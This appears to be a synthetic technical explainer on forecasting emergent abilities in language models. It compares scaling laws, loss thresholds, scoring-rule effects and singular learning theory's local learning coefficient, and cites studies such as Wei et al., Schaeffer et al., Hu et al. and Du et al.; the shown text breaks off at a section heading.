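# Forecasting emergent abilities: learning coefficients compared with scaling laws, loss thresholds and scoring effects

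## What is being forecast, and what a learning coefficient measures

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its pretraining loss is its average prediction error on similar text. As developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), text and computing power, the loss falls along a curve that a fitted formula, called a scaling law, predicts quite closely. Such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks are less regular. On some tasks, every model up to a certain size does no better than guessing, but a larger one does much better.

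Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this definition omits two things the authors plainly cared about, that the ability arrives suddenly and that nobody could foresee it from the smaller models. The second matters more for forecasting. If we add it to the definition and count training time as well as size, an emergent ability is one that is absent in smaller or less trained models, present in larger or more trained ones, and not foreseen from the earlier models.

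Researchers drew a wrong conclusion from the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, scored at chance on it with one worked example in the prompt. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design, and its score jumped well above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so more scale had been enough.

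Developers do not write abilities into a model, and they test for most of them only after training. CSET gives the example of a dangerous ability to find and exploit serious software flaws. If that ability appears suddenly instead of building up visibly, there is less time to prepare safeguards, and regulators get no warning from earlier models. Testing after training is also slow. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, completed a trial on whether language models help people plan biological attacks almost a year after GPT-4 was released. It is also far easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one.

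### What a forecaster can state

A forecast of emergence can be about which ability will appear, in what order several will appear, when one will appear, or how much warning a signal gives and how often the signal is wrong. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

The least demanding kind of forecast names an ability that may emerge without saying when. Wei and colleagues, for example, list dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored at chance, and regard them as prime candidates for future emergence. Researchers have also asked, more specifically, whether a model that has not yet been trained will memorise a particular passage of its training text. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes baselines that predict this from smaller, fully trained models and from checkpoints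 of the run in question (copies of the model saved during training). No method can predict an ability that nobody thought to measure, a limit that CSET notes.

A forecaster can correctly predict the order in which abilities emerge without knowing how sharp any of the jumps will be. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sets sharpness aside and examines which tasks become feasible before others. This still requires defining when an ability emerges, and two definitions are common: the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed level, or the first at which it reaches some fraction of the model's own best score. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, abandoned the second definition after it failed twice, in one case because a single outlier late in training had raised the best score.

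A forecast of when an ability will emerge needs a scale, such as training steps or computing power. In one example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models (trained them further) on the target task. Fine-tuning makes the ability show up in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the researchers used the size of this shift to predict whether the ability would be present in models trained with up to four times more compute. That range is useful, though modest compared with the roughly tenfold difference in compute between the two PaLM models above.

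Whether a signal works as a warning depends on its lead time and its false-alarm rate. Howe's definitions of both are simple enough to adopt. The lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the event, and an alarm that comes after the event gets no credit. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the ability never appears but the alarm goes off anyway. Measuring it requires runs in which the ability never appears. Published model families rarely include such runs, so Howe had to make them, for example by removing from the training data whatever the ability depends on.

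A signal can also rank runs perfectly by when an ability appears and still give no warning of it. Howe trained 30 small transformers (the network design behind current language models) that differed only in their seed, the random choice of starting weights and data order. A rule based on the training loss and a rule based on an internal precursor ranked the runs equally well by when the ability appeared, each with a rank correlation of 0.977. However, the loss rule gave a median of 50 steps' notice, while the precursor rule gave 975. Howe had planned to compare the rules on rank correlation alone, and reports that plan as a mistake. This is a single-author preprint on very small models, but the difference between ranking runs and giving warning does not depend on its exact figures.

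### Three horizontal axes, four methods

"Sudden" describes the shape of a curve, and the shape depends on what runs along the bottom of the plot.

Wei and colleagues plot performance against model size, which they measure by training compute or number of parameters. Each point is a separate, fully trained model. Size is a rough guide to ability. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's earlier LaMDA with 137 billion did not. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on how the models are built as much as on the task.

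Training step is another possible axis. Each point is then a checkpoint of one run, and the aim is to predict what that network will be able to do later. Results can look completely different on the two axes. Howe examined public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In all three, the ability to continue a repeated random sequence appeared abruptly after about 2.1 billion tokens of training, so a plot against model size at that point in training shows no difference between them.

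Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how Bayesian learning changes with the amount of data. This is easy to confuse with the number of training steps, because a network sees more text as it trains. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of the parameters and revises all of them in light of n examples. The result, called the posterior, depends on which examples were used but not on a path through the parameters. Gradient training does follow a path, so where the weights can go next depends on where they are now. When the posterior switches from one kind of solution to another as n grows, the change is called a Bayesian phase transition. A rapid change of solution during ordinary training is called a dynamical transition. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, expects the two to resemble each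 other, but in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he said that no rigorous argument yet justifies the step from one to the other.

Four methods for explaining or forecasting emergence use these axes differently. Extrapolating a scaling law means fitting a curve to the losses of small models and using it to predict the loss of a larger one. Looking for a loss threshold means finding the pretraining loss at which performance on a task rises above chance. The scoring-rule explanation, which a Stanford group proposed in 2023, attributes the jump to discontinuous metrics such as exact match, which give each answer full credit or none. This method redraws the curve with a continuous metric that gives partial credit. Singular learning theory treats a network as having several possible solutions, each a region of parameter space where the network computes its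 answers in a particular way, and weighs the loss of each solution against its complexity.

| Method | Horizontal axis | What the method supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling law | Model size (parameters, compute, text) | A curve for pretraining loss |
| Loss threshold | Pretraining loss, which a scaling law converts into model size | A cut-off for each task |
| Scoring rule | Model size | A different vertical axis |
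| Learning coefficient | Amount of data in the theory, training step in most experiments | A complexity for each solution or checkpoint |

The loss threshold uses a different but closely related axis. Wei and colleagues drew one of their plots against perplexity, another form of pretraining loss, and it looked much like the plot against compute because the two were correlated in the models they used. They warned that this correlation might not last as training methods change. The learning coefficient is the only entry in the table whose theory and experiments use different axes.

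### The learning coefficient as a volume

In singular learning theory, the learning coefficient, written λ, measures complexity. It is based on how many parameter settings are nearly as good as the best one.

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss exceeds the minimum by w². If the tolerance for extra loss is 0.01, every w between −0.1 and 0.1 is good enough. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000, to 0.000001, shrinks this range to between −0.001 and 0.001, which is 100 times narrower. The width of the range is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, and the exponent, 1/2, is the learning coefficient λ.

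Suppose instead that the extra loss is w⁴, which gives the valley a much flatter floor. At a tolerance of 0.01 the good region extends about 0.32 on either side of zero, and at 0.000001 it extends about 0.032. The same 10,000-fold cut in tolerance makes the region only 10 times narrower. The width is proportional to the fourth root of the tolerance, so λ = 1/4.

For a network with many weights, width becomes volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define V(ε) as the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at a given minimum. As ε shrinks,

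V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out. The λ in this formula is the local learning coefficient, or LLC: the learning coefficient at one particular parameter setting. There is a reading in terms of information too. Halving an already small tolerance takes λ more bits to pin the parameters down, half a bit for the w² valley and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. That is the sense in which a solution with a lower λ is simpler.

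Classical statistics assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around its minimum, as a sum of d squares does. In that case λ = d/2, so the parameter count determines λ. Neural networks break this assumption. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, so one can double the weights going into it and halve those coming out without changing what the network computes. Murfet gave Filan the example of a loss with ten parameters that is a sum of only eight squares. The other two directions are free, meaning that moving along them doesn't change the loss, so λ is 8/2 rather than 10/2. Counting free directions isn't always enough to find λ, because directions can be flat to different degrees. The curvature at the bottom of the w⁴ valley is zero, as it is along a free direction, but the w⁴ direction adds 1/4 to λ and a free direction adds nothing.

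Lau and colleagues have an example that removes the parameter count from the picture altogether. Their model has one parameter, w, between 0 and 1, and its output is

f(x, w) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x).

At w = 1 the model computes f₁, a simple function such as returning the input unchanged. At w = 0 it computes f₂, a random lookup table. If f₁ is the correct function, the error near w = 1 is proportional to the distance from w = 1, so the loss grows as the square of that distance and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is correct, the error near w = 0 is proportional to w⁸, so the loss grows as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. The lookup table's λ is eight times smaller, even though most people would call it the more complicated function. So λ measures how much of this particular model's parameter space a solution takes up, which need not match how complicated the solution looks to a person. The paper acknowledges that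 the example is contrived and conjectures that λ matches apparent complexity better in real networks.

The learning coefficient λ is relevant to forecasting because Bayesian learning trades it off against loss. When there is little data, Bayesian learning can favour a simple solution with a higher loss, and past a critical sample size it switches to a more accurate solution with a higher λ.

### Estimating λ from a checkpoint

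Exact values of λ are hard to come by. Murfet described the older state of the field as one PhD student computing the coefficient of one model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) contains an algorithm that always terminates, for polynomials in two variables. For a transformer with millions of weights, researchers estimate. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

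λ̂(w*) = nβ × [average of Lₙ(w) over sampled w − Lₙ(w*)].

Here w* is the full set of weights at the checkpoint, and Lₙ is the loss averaged over n training examples. The average in the formula is over nearby weight settings w that a sampling procedure visits. A higher inverse temperature β keeps the sampler more tightly confined to settings with low loss. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n. With a million examples, nβ is then about 72,000, so if the sampled settings have an average loss 0.001 higher than the checkpoint's, the estimate is about 72.

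The one-weight valleys show why the recipe works. The sampler visits each w with a probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). The average loss of the points it visits is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying these averages by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the exponents of the volume law.

In practice the sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the checkpoint, and at each step it computes the gradient on a small batch of data, moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and adds random noise. After discarding the early steps, one averages the losses from the rest. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

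One more ingredient keeps the sampler near the checkpoint. The full sampling probability is proportional to

exp(−nβ · Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²),

and the second part, the localising term, pulls the sampler back towards w* with a strength γ. Without it the sampler could drift into the region of some other solution, and the estimate would no longer describe this one. The term matters even more for checkpoints in the middle of training, because the definition of λ assumes a minimum and such a checkpoint is not at one. There is still a way down, and if the sampler finds it, the average loss can fall below the loss at w* and the estimate becomes negative. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the estimator throughout training all the same, and report stable values provided that γ is strong enough.

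A strong localising term (a large γ) makes the estimate too low. For the w² valley, the estimate is nβ/(2nβ + γ), which is close to the correct value of 1/2 only when γ is small compared with nβ. If γ is twice nβ, the estimate is 1/4, which is the correct value for w⁴. In a large network, the error is largest along directions where the loss rises gently, because the localising term easily outweighs the loss there. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the localised quantity equals the true coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

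Researchers currently choose the estimator's settings by judgement. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) fixes nβ at 1.77 and raises γ from 0.012 for a single attention head (a small unit of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text) to 0.100 for the full model, scaling the values by hand from a calibration on single heads. Because the settings differ, it would be unwise to compare the head's estimated learning coefficient directly with the full model's.

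The best evidence that these estimates are accurate comes from deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinear step in between, because their true learning coefficients are known. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) recovered the coefficient in randomly generated networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also estimated it for a small ReLU network using both SGLD and a slower method that uses the whole dataset for every gradient, and the two agreed for datasets from 100 to 100,000 examples. This agreement supports using small batches, but it doesn't show that the estimates are correct, because at the time nobody had calculated the true coefficient of any deep nonlinear network. There is also no guarantee that SGLD has run for long enough.

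Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, object to the approach more broadly. They regard the localising term as ad hoc, and they want to measure the volume itself at a realistic tolerance, whereas λ gives only the rate at which the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. Their method draws random directions from the checkpoint and measures how far one can go along each before the network's behaviour changes by a set amount. It needs few samples, but its simplest form almost always underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, and their correction only reduces the error. An advantage of λ is that it stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's outputs, while the volume at any fixed tolerance changes.

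Murfet told Filan that the absolute values of learning coefficient estimates for language models are most likely wrong, but that he has more confidence in how the estimates rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next.

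## Integer arithmetic: does the jump come from the scoring rule?

Addition is one of the best-known examples of an ability that appears with scale. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites scores that Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022 for three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

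In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that evaluators had produced many jumps of this kind through their choice of score. They disputed the claim that a model's outputs change sharply and unpredictably with scale. They argued that some reported emergent abilities look like artefacts of the analysis, not that language models can never have such abilities.

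### From one token to a whole answer

The argument starts with the loss on a single token of the answer. Suppose this loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose the correct answer has L tokens and the evaluator uses exact match, so every token must be right. If the model's chances on the different tokens are independent, the expected score is about p^L. For an answer of five tokens:

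| Chance p of getting one token right | Exact match, p⁵ | Average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.2 and the number of wrong tokens falls by one. Exact match rises by 0.14 on the first step and 0.42 on the second. Below p = 0.5, exact match is so close to zero that a model whose p has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 seems to have learned nothing. The last column falls in even steps. It is roughly the token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the correct answer.

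The formula implies that, with model size on a logarithmic axis, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right without making the rise steeper. With α = −1, for instance, a model needs five times as many parameters to reach a given score on five-token answers as on one-token answers. A model family's scores look flat on long sums when all its models are too small to reach the rise.

One of the argument's two assumptions is that a model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede in a footnote that this is not really true, but find that the approximation still reproduces the general shape of the published curves. The error could be large in principle. If a model always gets all five digits right or all five wrong, exact match equals the per-digit accuracy p, so p = 0.5 gives a score of 0.5 instead of the 0.03 expected under independence.

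The assumption that p rises smoothly matters more. Scaling laws describe the average loss over a large and varied body of text, and sums make up a tiny part of it, so the average could fall smoothly while the loss on sums dropped abruptly. Whether p rises smoothly therefore has to be measured for each task. If it does, a jump in exact match is no evidence of a sudden change in the model.

### Three tests

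Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3-family models that OpenAI let outsiders query in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt, and scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance. For answers of four or five digits, exact match showed the familiar jump as model size increased, while token edit distance improved steadily. As answers got longer, exact match fell geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, about as the formula implies.

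Because the outputs were identical, only the scoring rule can explain the difference between the two curves. The test is less informative about p because it includes only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Most of the jump falls in that gap, where a smooth rise and an abrupt one would fit the two endpoints equally well.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. If emergence belonged to the task and the model, it should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo calculated an emergence score for each combination of task, metric and model family, dividing the overall change in performance by a typical change from one model size to the next. Emergence appeared under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities in a list that Wei compiled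 by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise.

The 92% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics, most findings of any kind will appear under them. Berti and colleagues also object to the cut-off, which they give as an emergence score of 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. On the other side, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo point out that BIG-Bench gives many chances to find a jump by luck, since its roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families make about 88,000 combinations.

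The survey's more direct test used LaMDA, the only model family in it with published outputs. The researchers rescored tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grade. They used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The jumps disappeared, but Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks and say that one of them had shown no jump in the first place.

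For the third test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, an "ability" to rebuild images appeared suddenly for some cut-offs. They got the same effect from transformers that classify handwritten characters and from a convolutional network that reads digits, by giving credit only when the network classified several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

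### Measuring success rates near zero

A second problem with exact match at small scale is that a test may have too few questions to distinguish low accuracy from zero. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting a five-token answer right is about one in a thousand, and on a test of 100 questions it will score exactly zero about nine times out of ten. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic questions and found that all four GPT-3-family models scored above chance, even the smallest.

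Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, took more samples per question instead of writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, draws random answers from the model until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of tries. They stop at 100,000 tries, so they can detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000. They keep the score that people care about and reject the switch to a smoother metric, because a user can't tell from a curve of edit distances how often the sums will be right.

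They then derived a law for the success rate, which is the formula above with the answer length absorbed into the constant:

success(N) = exp(−c · N^(−α)), with α now positive.

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, with log(−log success) falling linearly in log N. For Ganguli's addition scores, a line through 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion reaches about 72% at 175 billion, where the measured score was 80%. So most of the jump can be extrapolated from the two low scores. This is a calculation after the fact, from two rounded numbers. If the 1% was really 0.6% or 1.4%, the forecast would be 79% or 65%.

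Hu and colleagues did this exercise properly. They trained two series of models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code alone and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the law to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the success rate of the largest model. One version fits a single curve to the whole test. The other fits a curve to each question and, for hard questions, also uses the model's loss on the correct answer.

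| Test | Measured success at 2.4 billion | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code (trained on code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing code (trained on the mixture) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date understanding (mixture) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emoji (mixture) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues' abstract reports an error of 0.05%, the smallest of the four. For the film titles, a task that researchers often cite as emergent, the per-question forecast was 19% too high. Even so, these are good forecasts of success rates that an ordinary test would have recorded as zero or nearly zero. The extrapolation is short, though, because the largest model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit. OpenAI has made a much bolder claim. According to Hu and colleagues, its GPT-4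 report described predicting task scores from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, but it didn't explain how and acknowledged that some abilities still could not be predicted.

Some tasks measured with PassUntil do not follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples, with 20 questions per task. On five, the line steepened as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. They call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed to produce a single correct answer in 100,000 tries, which left too little data to judge.

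This steepening is hard to explain by the scoring rule. Hu and colleagues prove that if an answer needs several steps, and the success rate on each step follows the law, the line for the whole answer can only stay straight or flatten, because the easy steps improve first and progress then depends on the hardest one. Requiring every token to be right can therefore produce a jump on an ordinary plot, but not a line that steepens on theirs, so the success rate on at least one step must depart from the law.

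Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several circuits (sub-networks that each perform a particular computation) for the same task, and that the one with the highest success rate determines the score. The line then steepens when a faster-improving circuit overtakes a slower one. This resembles the competing solutions of singular learning theory, except that complexity doesn't affect which circuit determines the score. The evidence is weak, because they fitted a two-circuit curve to 20-question tests and describe their own validation as superficial.

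### Smooth scores that remain hard to predict

PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, which make up a large share of the standard benchmarks. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and this hides any small improvement. A continuous score such as the Brier score is the natural alternative and worked for LaMDA, but a later paper with the same lead author gives reason to doubt this remedy.

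Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, scored checkpoints from five open model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the model's score tracked training compute. They then looked for the step in the calculation from raw probabilities to accuracy where this relationship broke down.

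The calculation begins with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. The evaluator next keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After this step, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, and converting it to right-or-wrong accuracy weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

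Multiple-choice accuracy and the Brier score both depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options, which the probability of the correct answer alone does not determine. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and there are three other options. If each of the others gets 0.2, the model picks the correct answer. If one of them gets 0.6, the model picks that one and scores zero. The Brier score, summed over the four options, is 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, where lower is better.

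The problem also doesn't average out over a large test. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain that moving probability from one wrong option to another can change an answer from right to wrong or have no effect, depending on how close each option was to being chosen, so the movements don't cancel. They found that the probability of wrong options tends to rise along with that of the correct one as compute grows, so one might fit a scaling law to every option of every question. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether such laws would extrapolate.

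An average score can also stay flat while performance on different questions moves in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that as models grow, performance on hard questions falls and then rises, while performance on easy questions rises, falls, and then improves steadily. The two trends offset each other for a while, and the overall score rises sharply only once performance on the easy questions starts improving steadily again. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to forecast where that happens. Their method requires splitting the test by difficulty but does not require a smoother score.

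A continuous score is therefore not necessarily predictable. It removes the jumps created by marking answers simply right or wrong, but forecasters can predict it only if it depends on quantities whose trends they know. Arithmetic is the easier case, because the model writes out its answer and there is no list of wrong options to rescale against.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Berti and colleagues find the edit-distance curves less regular than Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claim, and they doubt that the metric measures arithmetic. A model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They also note that the plots showing small models above chance use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

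These objections matter to someone who wants to use the model, since a sum with four of its five digits correct is useless, but they matter less to a forecaster, who needs a quantity that starts to move early, even if it doesn't measure skill. On that view, both sides can be right about the same plot, because the jump in usefulness was real and anyone who had measured the small models finely enough could have seen it coming.

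The more serious reply is that some continuous scores jump too. Wei and colleagues had already found jumps in partial-credit scores on modified arithmetic (calculations that sometimes follow an altered rule), naming chemical elements, French–English translation and phonetic transcription, as Berti and colleagues recount. The translation example is weaker than it looks because its jump, which Steinhardt also reported, appears under BLEU, a score based on the word sequences an output shares with a reference translation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show in simulations that BLEU falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.1, so a score that gives partial credit need not be proportional to p.

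Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues that avoids this difficulty. Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large quantity of web text and measured how well models learned the facts. Learning began abruptly as model size increased, and also as the share of biographies increased. Both transitions were visible in the loss on held-out data, which is the average of −log p. Because p itself rose abruptly, the scoring rule does not explain the jumps. Du and colleagues, whose loss-threshold experiments are covered in the next case, also found jumps that remained under the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) traces some sudden breakthroughs to differences between random seeds.

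However, Berti and colleagues summarise a re-analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Sun and Wang took public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. For each benchmark, they fitted a smooth curve of score against model size, allowing for differences between architectures. Scores rose gradually and unevenly. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones, and beyond those sizes some scores fell.

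Most of these benchmarks score answers as right or wrong, so a discontinuous metric does not always produce a jump. But the analysis is weak evidence about any single family of models, because it pools models with different developers, training text and further training. If each family jumped at a different size, the pooled curve would still be gradual, and the fitting method also favours smooth curves. To predict how a family's next, larger model will perform, a forecaster needs the results for that family.

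### What the account forecasts for a sum

A forecaster can use this account to predict the shape of the exact-match curve from the per-token accuracy p at several model sizes and the length of the answer. A model reaches 50% on five-token answers when p is about 0.87, and on ten-token answers when p is about 0.93. If p is the same for both lengths, the shorter answers become reliable first. When the success rate follows Hu's law, a forecaster can also extrapolate it from measurements in small models to a somewhat larger one.

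The account does not forecast when p will rise. A scaling law fitted before the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 existed would have given that model's average loss on ordinary text, but neither the law nor the exponent L contains any information about sums. The account also does not forecast on which task p will rise next. Addition and multiplication have the same formula, so researchers have to measure p separately for each. If p is still flat in every available model, as it may be before an abrupt transition of the kind Gu and colleagues found, there is no trend to extend.

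Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could not have estimated a learning coefficient for the GPT-3 family, because the estimator needs the weights and their gradients and they could only send the models prompts. We cannot tell from the models' outputs whether p rose on addition because a procedure for carrying digits replaced a cruder solution, or because one solution slowly became more accurate.

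## Exam and maths benchmarks: from model size to pretraining loss to ability

A forecaster can predict a planned model's exam performance in two steps. A scaling law gives the pretraining loss that a model of that size should reach, and a second curve converts that loss into an exam score. The first step is now routine, so most of the difficulty is in finding the shape of the second curve.

Three benchmarks matter most here. MMLU contains four-option exam questions on subjects such as US history, law and computer science. C-Eval is a similar Chinese benchmark. GSM8K contains maths word problems, for which the model writes out its reasoning and then a final number.

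### From model size to loss

If the amount of training text stays fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α.

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is. The positive constant α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as the model grows, and N₀ is the model size at which the loss is 1 nat above L∞. Nats are the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

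Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, start from a version that also includes the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

E reflects how unpredictable the text itself is. When D is fixed, the last term is constant, so L∞ in the shorter formula includes it. As models trained on the same text get bigger, their loss therefore approaches a minimum that more text would lower.

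Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They fitted their law to models of at most 411 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of two far larger runs, one with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, the other with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. The small experiments took 300 times less compute than the runs they predicted. The predictions were accurate, but predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict its exam scores.

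### From loss to score

The most thorough study of the second step, from pretraining loss to ability, is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same architecture, the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All the models took the same twelve tests, six in English and six in Chinese.

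When plotted against pretraining loss, scores from all three main models fell on one curve, but when plotted against training compute, they formed separate curves on most tests. On eight tests, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually.

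Du and colleagues find it surprising that four tests with different languages and answer formats share a threshold, a pretraining loss of 2.2. This is a little less surprising because one test is a translation of another and C-Eval resembles MMLU. That leaves two kinds of test, too few to suggest that the next hard test will have the same threshold.

The experiment also shows why a threshold in model size is a poor way to predict ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored above chance on these tests after training on 3 trillion tokens. None of the 28 smaller runs did, including those with 6 billion parameters, which were trained on at most 250 billion tokens. Size alone misses this difference in training text, whereas pretraining loss reflects both.

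Du and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other people's models. They read the losses and scores of Meta's LLaMA models (7 to 65 billion parameters) off the plots in Meta's paper, and most points again lay on one curve for each of six tests. The exception was the largest model early in training, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss, possibly because Meta had smoothed its curves. The Pythia models also fit the pattern. But neither family can be used to test for thresholds, because even the largest Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta published no intermediate checkpoints of LLaMA.

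From these results Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. As a formula, with chance performance set to zero and η for the threshold,

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where f rises steadily as L falls. The formula makes two strong claims. One is that an ability, once gained, only improves as the loss falls further, which the later case of in-context regression contradicts. The other is that performance above η is flat. If that is right, the scores of models on the flat part contain no information about where η is, and Du and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that nobody can foresee such abilities by extending the performance of models with higher losses.

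### Does the bend depend on the score?

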